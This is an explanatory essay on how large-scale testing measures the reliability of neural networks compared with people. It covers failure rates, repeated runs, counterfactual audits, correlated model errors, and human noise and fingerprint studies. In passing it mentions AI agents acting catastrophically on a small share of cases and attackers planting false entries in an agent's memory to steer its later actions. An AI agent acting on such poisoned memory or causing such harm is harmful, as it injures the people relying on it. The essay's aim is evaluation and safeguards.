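# Comparing the reliability of neural networks and humans: what large-scale testing can and cannot show

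## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than rules written by a programmer. Such programs now read X-rays, steer cars, answer customers and write software. People do this work too, and anyone choosing between the two wants to know which fails less often. A common view is that testers can know a network's reliability better than any person's, because they can run the network on millions of inputs of their own choosing, which nobody can do with a person.

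Research on discrimination offers a clear version of this argument. The New York Times' *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) contrasts people, who give shifting, after-the-fact explanations of their behaviour, with algorithms, which investigators can examine by running them on chosen data. To measure racial discrimination by people, researchers must create real situations in which only race differs, whereas with an algorithm they can create equally controlled situations by choosing the data. This is a strong argument about one kind of failure, in which a decision depends on a factor that should not affect it. Whether it extends to reliability in general, and to rare and serious failures in particular, depends on what "reliability" and "thoroughly" mean.

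### What is under test

For a tester, a trained network is a fixed calculation. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. After training, the weights stay the same until someone changes them. The network receives an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, as numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers through its layers to produce an output, such as a label, a steering angle, or a risk score.

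Language models add a random step. At each point in a text, the network produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can switch the drawing off, so that the software always takes the most likely token, but the output may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the drawing switched off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes many users' requests together,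 and the number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

So engineers can remove that source of variation, but in ordinary use the random drawing stays on, and the model has some probability of failing on a given input. The system under test also includes more than the network. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include the data it retrieves, its tools, its memory and the people who oversee it, and they warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold after a change of model, prompt or tool.

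### Reliability, failure and the conditions of use

*Reliability* is the probability that a system or person does a task without failure, over a stated range of situations and for a stated period or number of cases. The choice between a period and a number of cases follows John Musa, an engineer who worked on software reliability at Bell Laboratories. His definition, as given in the course material *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), allows either time or "natural units", which might be miles for a driver or scans for a radiologist.

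A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a criterion fixed before the test. Much of the difficulty in comparing people with machines comes from choosing that criterion. In a study of 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, the US road-safety agency NHTSA counted any physical contact with a vehicle, object or pedestrian as a crash. This included hitting a kerb at more than 35 miles an hour, which few drivers would call a crash. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Both rules make sense for a machine that writes down its reasoning, but people usually leave no such record, so a comparison would hold the model to a standard that nobody can check in a person.

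The *failure rate* is the share of cases, or the number per mile or hour, that end in failure under stated conditions. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate of λ per hour, reliability, the probability of running for t hours without failure, is R = e^(−λt). Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, assume this for software that nobody is changing. Their model of a well-formed claim is roughly that, at a stated level of confidence, the probability of 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in a probabilistically defined environment is at least 0.995. This is equivalent to at most about one failure per 200,000 hours.

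A failure rate depends on the environment as well as on the system being tested. The *operating distribution* is the mix of situations met in real use, with their frequencies. Software engineers call it the operational profile. For example, a driver might skid on one icy bend in 1,000 and never on a dry one. If one bend in 100 is icy, the driver skids once in 100,000 bends. In a hard winter, when one bend in five is icy, the same driver skids once in 5,000 bends, which is 20 times as often with no change in skill.

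### Average case and worst case

Suppose two systems each read 10,000 prescriptions. System A gets 100 wrong, always by garbling the date, which the pharmacist corrects. System B gets ten wrong, but one of them is a tenfold overdose. Average-case performance is the share of cases a system gets right across the operating distribution, and B is better by this measure because it fails a tenth as often. Worst-case performance concerns the most damaging thing a system does on any input in the range, and A is much safer in this respect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) exclude safety from their overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for this reason. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) might behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and an average would hide that harm.

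Many writers use "worst-case" more loosely, to mean the rate at which very bad outcomes occur. Testers can estimate that rate from a sample of cases, but no sample, however large, can by itself rule out a worse outcome on an untested input.

### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

People who call the testing of a model exhaustive may have any of three things in mind.

Taken literally, exhaustive testing means running every possible input. That is feasible for very small systems. A controller that takes two 8-bit readings has 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all in moments. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the standard handwriting test MNIST, can take about 10^1,888 forms, far too many to test. Musa and Ackerman made the same point about ordinary programs in 1989, and added that an input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit out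 of thousands, so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. If a language model draws its tokens at random, even running every input once would not show that it always succeeds, because an input that passed once may fail on the next draw.

More often people mean very many inputs, as many as the tester can pay for. A million tests is far more than a person could take in any exam, but it is negligible compared with 10^1,888. Those tests give a good estimate of the failure rate if the tester samples inputs as often as they occur in real use, but they may be of little use for estimating it if the tester chose them because they were easy to collect.

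People may instead mean every kind of situation. The tester lists the kinds (night, rain, a child running into the road) and tries some examples of each. The list is complete only relative to one way of dividing situations into kinds. Passing the tests also doesn't give a failure rate unless the tester knows how often each kind occurs.

The usual claim is that testers can know a model's failure rate better than a person's. Supporting it requires testing the model on very many inputs drawn to match the operating distribution, but Musa and Ackerman's method avoids the need to test every possible input. People often also conclude that a model that has passed so many tests has no catastrophic failures left, which could only be shown by testing every possible input or by a mathematical proof. Showing that the model will still work reliably when conditions change requires, at least, tests with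 good coverage of the kinds of situations it may meet.

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components cannot currently meet the failure rate that safety-critical work requires, on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Trust in traditional systems rests on properties that engineers can prove, but Sifakis regards AI systems as opaque and unpredictable. Very large test suites help less than one might expect, because the number of tests needed grows as failures become rarer.

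### How reliable are people?

A precisely measured failure rate can still be high, and there is a strong intuition that people fail far less often than models. Alyssa Vance (2022) estimated the difference in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The United States has around one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. Good models of the time misread about one MNIST digit in 1,000, and the text generators of Redwood Research, a group studying worst-case performance, failed about once in 33,000 times. Vance concluded that humans were more reliable by around five orders of magnitude, and made similar estimates for pilots, surgeons and sport shooters. These were "only rough Fermi estimates", but Vance was confident that any method of calculation would show people to be many orders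 of magnitude more reliable.

The model figures in this comparison date from 2022. Self-driving fleets have since built up crash records that allow a per-mile comparison with human drivers. Vance's point that benchmarks reward average-case performance, while driving requires something else, has held up better than the numbers. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but their combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. They ran too few tests to show anything about failures as rare as road deaths.

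On the human side, the death rate is a count and the 100 decisions a mile is a guess. Write n for the number of decisions per mile on which a life depends, p for the probability that the driver gets one of them wrong, and f for the share of those wrong decisions that end in a death. Deaths per mile are then n × p × f, so p = 10⁻⁸ / (n × f). Vance's estimate takes n as 100 and f as 1. Other values are no less plausible:

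| Critical decisions per mile (n) | Share of wrong ones that kill (f) | Wrong critical decisions (p) | Human lead over the 2022 text generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | about 300,000 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 million | about 3,000 times |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | about 30 times |

If only one decision a mile is critical, the estimate drops by a factor of 100. If 99 out of 100 bad critical decisions also end harmlessly because another driver brakes or a seat belt holds, it drops by another factor of 100. The mileage record fits every row of the table equally well. The last column still compares driving decisions with pieces of generated text, which are different units.

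Several replies to Vance's post dispute the decision count. One commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile; they make many more small ones, and can easily correct most of the wrong ones with the next. The American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) recorded 143,695 errors, about one for every 0.4 mile. At the death rate of the early 1960s, around five per 100 million miles, that makes some 50 million recorded errors for each death. A stricter or looser definition of error would change this figure, but hardly enough to alter the conclusion that drivers' errors are very common and rarely fatal. The road figure therefore measures error and recovery together, while a handwriting test gives the model one answer and no chance to correct it. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, noted that a driver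 who does not understand what lies ahead can slow down, and guessed that a digit classifier allowed to answer "I don't know" on the most confusing images would make far fewer outright mistakes. One reply questioned whether this would work as easily on harder tasks.

Other commenters credited the surroundings, arguing that people built roads, vehicles and procedures around human mistakes, and that a task people could not do reliably would either not exist or exist in a more forgiving form. The historical record supports this view. *Imperiled Freedom of the Open Road* (Sports Illustrated, 1962) reports that US road deaths fell from 12 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1941 to 5.1, over a period in which roads, cars and hospital emergency care all improved. With the 1941 figure, Vance's calculation gives one fatal error in about 830 million decisions, twelve times worse than in 2022. Better judgement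 at the wheel is unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

The commenter JBlack fairly replied that if people are reliable only inside such arrangements, and machines cannot use them, then people are still the better choice for the job. That holds when deciding whether to replace drivers on today's roads. But it does not make the death rate a measure of human ability, and the arrangements can change. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that systems designed to accommodate fallible humans may need to be redesigned and re-evaluated before fallible AI components can work in them.

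The choice of unit can even reverse the impression the figures give. In Dingus, Klauer and colleagues' *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (2006), drivers covered about 2 million miles in almost 43,000 hours. At that pace, 100 million miles take a little over 2 million hours, so one death per 100 million miles is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A driving record that looks superhuman per decision is therefore about 50 times worse per hour than Sifakis requires of a safety-critical machine.

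## What can be done to a model and not to a person

The best evidence of how reliable people are is often a record of what has already happened, such as road deaths. Nobody can send the same driver round the same icy bend 1,000 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. A tester with access to a model can do something very close to that, along with four other things that are difficult or impossible with a person.

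| Operation | Question it answers | Nearest human substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a case with no memory of the last attempt | How often does the system succeed on this case? | Slip the same case into a person's work again weeks later |
| Run copies in parallel | How does this one system do across many thousands of cases? | Test many people, which measures the group |
| Change one feature and hold the rest fixed | Does the decision depend on that feature? | Send an employer matched applications that differ in one respect |
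| Replay a past decision | Would the system decide the same way again, and what would have changed the result? | Ask the person, or read notes from the time |
| Inspect the training data and objective | What did the system learn from, and what did its makers train it to achieve? | Look at the person's education, instructions and pay incentives |

### Repeating a case

A tester can run a language model on the same input 1,000 times in an afternoon, and if every run starts from the same stored state, nothing carries over from one to the next. The tester can also run 1,000 copies at once, and because the copies have the same weights, all the results are evidence about one system. A radiologist who sees the same scan twice may recognise it, so researchers measuring a person's consistency wait some weeks and hide the scan among others. Even then, each person supplies only a few repeats and may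 have learned something in between. Having 1,000 radiologists each read the same scan once would show how the profession does on that scan, but almost nothing about any one radiologist.

Repeating each task matters because two very different systems can have the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each average 60% on the same ten tasks. The first always completes the same six and fails the other four. The second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. An operator can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those four tasks, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

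Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then they average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

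A task on which every run succeeds scores 1. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.8², or 0.64, and at p = 0.5 it is 0. The first of the two agents above scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. A score well below 1 is reasonable at p = 0.9, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt gets through five attempts without a failure only 59% of the time.

The score is also 1 when p = 0, so an agent that never succeeds counts as perfectly consistent. A small number of runs inflates the score. An agent whose true chance of success is 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so its score will average 0.2 over sets of five runs.

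The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers kept 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

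Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the study's online results page, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84. The least accurate agent, which completed 12.9% of the tasks, and the most accurate, which completed 79.2%, both scored 0.84, though the first was consistent mainly in failing. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* shows that one of the newer models completed 62.8% of the GAIA tasks but had an outcome consistency of only 0.60.

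On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 20.5% for an older model (Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench*) to 79.5% for a newer one (Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench*), while outcome consistency rose only from 0.761 to 0.829. These figures fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. If there were three, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the two models on consistency, though it fits the study's overall finding of slow progress. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more from run to run.

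A model that is good enough at its job may be consistent as a result. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that always succeeds, but dispute how close to that a model must come. In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

### Changing one feature

In the same study, the researchers ran a simple counterfactual test. They reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, then divided accuracy on the new wordings by accuracy on the original. On GAIA the ratio ranged from 1.00, meaning no loss, down to 0.66 for the least accurate agent, which lost a third of its successes when only the wording changed. Most of the agents coped better with tool failures that the researchers introduced deliberately than with rewording.

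The fullest argument for testing algorithms in this way comes from law, where the feature that matters is more often race or sex. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) concede that these systems are opaque. They say it is mathematically impossible to tell what a trained algorithm will do by reading its code, and that the only way to know is to run it. But running it is easy. If it turns down a job applicant, an investigator can change one entry on the application, run the algorithm again and see whether the answer changes.

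Nobody can do this with a human manager, and asking the manager is a poor substitute. People accused of discrimination may lie. Kleinberg and colleagues add that even a sincere account can be wrong, because honest people may not know why they made a decision. They cite psychological research in which people's choices had causes they were unaware of.

The nearest thing to a counterfactual test on people is a field experiment with fictitious job applications. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method from the civil-rights groups of the 1940s and 1950s, through government-sponsored housing tests in the 1970s in which real people posed as tenants and buyers, to written applications in which researchers control every detail. In the best-known of these, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (who also co-wrote the legal argument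 above) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four CVs each, varying the names. White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, which means that Black-sounding names drew about a third fewer, not about 50% fewer as Vecchione and colleagues report.

That experiment is strong evidence about a labour market but weak evidence about any one employer, since four CVs are far too few to separate prejudice from chance. It is even weaker evidence about the person who read them. Many later studies send each employer a single application, which arouses less suspicion, and compare only the totals. These studies can detect discrimination without identifying who discriminated, a result Vecchione and colleagues describe with a borrowed phrase, "villainy without villains". The method also covers only one stage of hiring. Of more than 100 such studies in a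 review that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the callback. There are ethical limits too, because every false application takes up the time of someone who did not agree to take part.

A tester can submit both versions of 10,000 applications to one identifiable algorithm without burdening any employer. If the algorithm is a language model that draws its tokens at random, the tester needs to run each version several times. If each version is run only once, a model that approves an application 60% of the time regardless of the name on it will still give the two versions different answers 48% of the time by chance.

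Vecchione and colleagues cite a deeper objection, which applies to tests of both people and algorithms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that an experimenter cannot change a person's race or gender while leaving everything else about them the same. Being Black in America affects where people live, which schools they attend, which clubs they join and how others treat them. An experimenter who changes the name but keeps the school, address and hobbies fixed has removed much of what race consists of. The name may also signal things the experimenter did not intend, such as social class.

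Many hiring algorithms don't take race or sex as an input, so a tester can't switch it and see whether the decision changes. These algorithms can still respond to details that correlate with race or sex. For example, a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Auditors of such systems usually compare results or accuracy between groups instead, but those comparisons depend on who is in the sample. A system that treats two groups alike in its training data may not do so among next year's applicants.

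The objection has less force for most of the features that matter to reliability. The date format on a prescription or the maker's label in the corner of an X-ray can be changed without changing anything else about the patient, so a test that changes only the label does isolate its effect. The larger limitation is that a counterfactual test shows only whether an output depends on the feature someone thought to change, so a model could pass every such test for race, wording and date format and still misread one X-ray in five.

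### Replaying a decision and examining the training

Months after a bank refuses a loan, the customer may want to know why. A loan officer who made the decision can consult notes and memory. If the bank used a model and kept everything needed to rerun the decision, an investigator can run the same application through the same version, then try variations to find out what would have led to approval.

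Kleinberg and colleagues would also examine how the algorithm was trained. They distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the algorithm that produced the screener from past data and a chosen objective. Suppose a firm trains a screener to pick the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and the screener recommends few women. The gap might come from the objective, the information the screener receives about applicants, a failure of the training to find the best rule, or real differences in the applicants' qualifications. If the firm used to give women poorer sales territories, past revenue understates what they can do, and an investigator who can see the objective and the data can find this out. With a human sales manager, an outsider would have to guess what the manager was looking for.

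According to Kleinberg and colleagues, all this depends on the law requiring firms to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Without these requirements, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. If a firm has deleted the old version of its algorithm, an investigator has less to go on than when investigating a manager, who can at least answer questions.

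Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least the ability to send the system inputs of their choice and see the outputs, but need not see inside it. This access lets the auditor test the system before release and on situations that have not yet arisen, protects the owner's trade secrets, and produces evidence that clearly concerns the system itself. It can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An outsider with only this access can carry out the first three operations in the table, but needs the owner's cooperation for the other two.

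Examining the objective also reveals less about a language model than about the screening algorithms that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. A screening algorithm predicts one stated outcome, such as revenue. Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Knowing this does little to explain why the model misread a particular contract.

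### When a repeat is a true repeat

The advantage of repeating a test depends on running the same system each time, and on that system being the one people use. This requires several conditions that modern systems often don't meet.

Repeated tests measure a single system only if its weights stay the same. A company can replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name, so a tester who doesn't record the version may average results from two different systems. Some newer systems also turn their own experience into lasting changes to their weights. Pan and colleagues propose treating each such change like a repair to a machine, by giving it a version number, testing the system again and continuing to monitor it.

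The prompt, settings, tools and documents have to stay the same too. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, so repeated tests of the language model alone would not reveal the problem.

A model's settings can matter as much as its weights. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The two sides disagreed about which configuration counted as the product. Amazon objected that the test had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default of 80%, which real users were likely to leave in place.

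Random variation in a model's answers does not stop a tester from estimating how often it succeeds on a case, since more runs give a better estimate. It does prevent exact replay of a past output, unless the operator stored the random choices and controlled the rounding. Thinking Machines got identical answers by rewriting the calculations, but someone who tests a model through a company's online service cannot do this. Rabanser and colleagues switched off the random drawing of tokens where they could, but the setting was not available for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The researchers add that their scores may overstate the consistency users get when the drawing is on.

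Lasting memory is a more serious problem. An agent that keeps task lists, permissions and notes between sessions acts partly on what it stored earlier, as an employee does. The tester can restore a saved copy of the memory and start again, but the result then holds only for that memory, and two customers' copies of the same agent will come to differ as they work. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's memory that could steer its later actions.

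Resetting an agent doesn't reset its surroundings. In many GAIA tasks, the agent uses live websites, whose contents can change between runs. τ-bench runs in a closed simulation with its own database, which a tester can restore to its starting state. This makes the conditions more consistent across runs, but the setting is less like real work.

### The price of copying

Suppose two pharmacists check every prescription, and each misses one in 100 dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only once in 10,000. Two copies of one model that miss the same errors would still miss one in 100 as a pair. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which multiplying the separate failure rates of agents built on the same model badly underestimated how often they failed together.

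Running a model several times and taking the majority answer removes only the part of the error that comes from chance, so no number of runs will correct a case the model always gets wrong. With three runs, majority voting raises accuracy from 90% to 97% on a case the model gets right 90% of the time, but lowers it from 10% to 3% on a case the model gets right 10% of the time.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models, measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time, though the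 researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, but the vote would probably have made up for this if the models' errors had been independent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer. That is weak evidence, since 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would do as well.

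*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means that one model's error gives no indication of another's and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion. It rose slightly, to 0.78, when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions, so the paper's estimate that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's is rough. Any group of forecasters will also have some correlation in their errors, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. Still, the gap is wide enough to support the general point that models' errors are more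 correlated than people's.

Human errors are only partly independent. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and the job-application experiments show employers sharing a prejudice. But 10,000 drivers differ in eyesight, habits and experience, so a low sun on a wet road will cause some of them to make mistakes and not others. If the same conditions trigger a flaw in a driving model, every copy on that road can fail the same evening. The model and the drivers could have the same failure rate per mile over a year, with the model's failures concentrated in a few days.

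One benefit of copying is that a tester who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and the company can correct the whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do for 10,000 human drivers.

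## How human reliability is measured, and what the measurements show

Researchers cannot return a radiologist to the same mental state and repeat a test 1,000 times, so they measure human reliability less directly. They give the same cases to many experts, give one expert an old case again, hide cases with known answers in ordinary work, test crews in simulators, or count the errors that an organisation records. These methods measure different things, so a low error rate on one does not rule out a high rate on another.

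### The same cases for many experts

A *noise audit* gives identical cases to many people who do the same job and measures how far their answers differ. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the best-known audit in their book *Noise* (2021). According to their essay on the book, quoted in MindBlog (2021), 48 underwriters at a large insurance company read realistic summaries of risks and set premiums for them, as they did every day.

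To compare two underwriters, Kahneman divides the difference between their premiums by the average of the two, as he explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The insurance company's executives expected a difference of about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If one underwriter quotes $1,000, a 10% difference puts the other at about $1,100, and a 55% difference puts the other at about $1,760. The company's claims adjusters differed by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, Kahneman said that the company had been completely unaware of the problem.

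Nobody knew the right premium for any of these cases, so the audit could not count errors. It could only measure how much the judgements varied, which sets a minimum for their average squared error. That error equals the square of the judgements' bias (how far their average lies from the truth) plus their variance (how far they scatter around that average). The audit could not detect a bias that every underwriter shared, so it would find no noise if they all charged exactly double the right premium.

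Kahneman and his co-authors divide noise into three parts. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), some are harsh on particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same judge may decide the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). An audit in which each person judges each case once can measure level noise, but it can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

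Researchers can sometimes run an audit on existing records. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts had given to published biomedical papers. Differences in the experts' overall harshness accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the papers for 18%. When the researchers also allowed for experts weighting features such as novelty differently, the experts' share rose to 61%, and papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

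The simpler result is safer because the experts themselves chose the labels that described each paper's features, so someone who liked a paper might both label it a new finding and rate it highly. The papers also varied less than papers in general do, since experts had recommended all of them and the lowest available grade was "Good". Even so, the ratings reflected differences between raters more than differences between papers.

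### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can measure failures only in cases where they know the truth. Fingerprint examination suits this well. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a clear print from a known person and decides whether they match, don't match, or the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can collect both prints themselves, so they know whether the prints came from the same finger. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* describes this approach as treating education, experience and procedure as a single unit with inputs and outputs, much as an outside tester treats a model.

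*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers chose difficult pairs, and found the non-matching ones by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked alike. In 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, examiners declared six false matches, or about 0.15%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of ever having wrongly ruled out a match since their training.

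Those are failure rates for a group. Each examiner saw only about 33 non-matching pairs, and an examiner who declares a false match once in 50 such pairs would make no false matches in 33 about half the time. The study therefore could not precisely measure any individual's rate of false matches.

A few people may make most of the errors. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners and found false matches in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, most of them made by one participant. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) found the same pattern among 173 people who compared bullets and cartridge cases. A court can therefore learn little about a particular examiner from an average error rate.

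The measured error rate also depends on how researchers count cases in which the expert declines to answer. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 wrong attributions in 3,713 decisions gave a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this total included inconclusive answers, in effect counting them as correct. Excluding them raises the rate to 3.6%. The difference is small here, but it would be large for an expert who gave firm answers only in easy cases. A fair comparison between people and a model that can answer "I don't know" counts refusals the same way for both.

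### The same person a second time

To measure occasion noise, researchers must give people cases they have already judged. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the original examiners after about seven months on 25 of the same pairs each, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and outright reversals were rare.

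Examiners repeated their errors much less often than their correct decisions. In the retest, they repeated none of the four false matches and only 68 of the 226 wrong exclusions (30%). Of the other 158 exclusions, 47 became correct matches and the rest became refusals to decide. Much of the disagreement between examiners came from prints on which individual examiners also changed their own decisions. On non-matching pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as with each other's.

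A recent medical example has a much shorter interval. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses in 2016 and 2017 that taught pathologists to estimate the percentage of a tumour's cells that carry the protein PD-L1. Doctors use thresholds of 1% and 50% to decide who receives the drug pembrolizumab. On the second day of the longer course, the pathologists rescored 15 cases from the day before under new labels. Across 4,441 pairs of readings, the two readings fell on opposite sides of the 1% threshold in 4.1% of pairs and on opposite sides of the 50% threshold in 8.6%.

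The organisers had chosen many cases close to the thresholds, where small changes matter most, which would make the pathologists look less consistent than they are at work. But the pathologists had just had expert training, and some may have recognised slides they had seen the day before, which would make them look more consistent. The company that ran the courses wrote the study, and Merck, which sells the drug, sponsored the training.

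High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the cases that matter. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, clinicians labelled X-rays in two rounds. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But most possible findings are absent from most X-rays, and leaving a finding unmarked in both rounds counts as agreement. For findings that a clinician did mark, agreement was only 0.38, which means roughly that a finding marked in one round had a 38% chance of being marked by the same clinician in the other.

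### Hidden tests, simulators and error records

The people in these studies, except the experts whose existing ratings Ward and colleagues analysed, knew they were judging test cases. Knowing this may have made them more or less careful than usual. One remedy is to slip cases with known answers into ordinary work. Airport security software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, and then tells the screener whether the image was a test. The crime laboratory in Houston sends its fingerprint examiners made-up cases among the real ones.

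CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises results from such test prints. The examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the database. This figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 7.5% of wrong exclusions in the 2011 study, because these examiners had to search a database, and the search software did not always offer the right person as a candidate. When it did, examiners wrongly ruled out the match only twice. Most of the missed matches therefore came from the combination of poor prints, software and examiner, and testing only the comparison step would not have revealed them.

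Instructors can use simulators to test how people handle emergencies that are too rare to observe often or too dangerous to stage. An airline can simulate an engine fire on take-off, and a power company can simulate a burst pipe in a reactor's cooling system. Instructors can repeat the emergency with other crews under nearly identical conditions. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and a particular emergency can surprise each crew only once.

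Records from operations come from real work, so they have the right mix of situations, and they can cover far more cases than any study. But an error enters the record only if someone notices it. A crash is hard to miss, but the fingerprint examiners had mostly not noticed their wrong exclusions. Kahneman pointed out to Frueh that underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium. They still grow more confident with experience, because they come to agree with their own earlier decisions. An organisation with very few recorded errors may make few errors, or it may have no way of finding them.

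### When targets are rare

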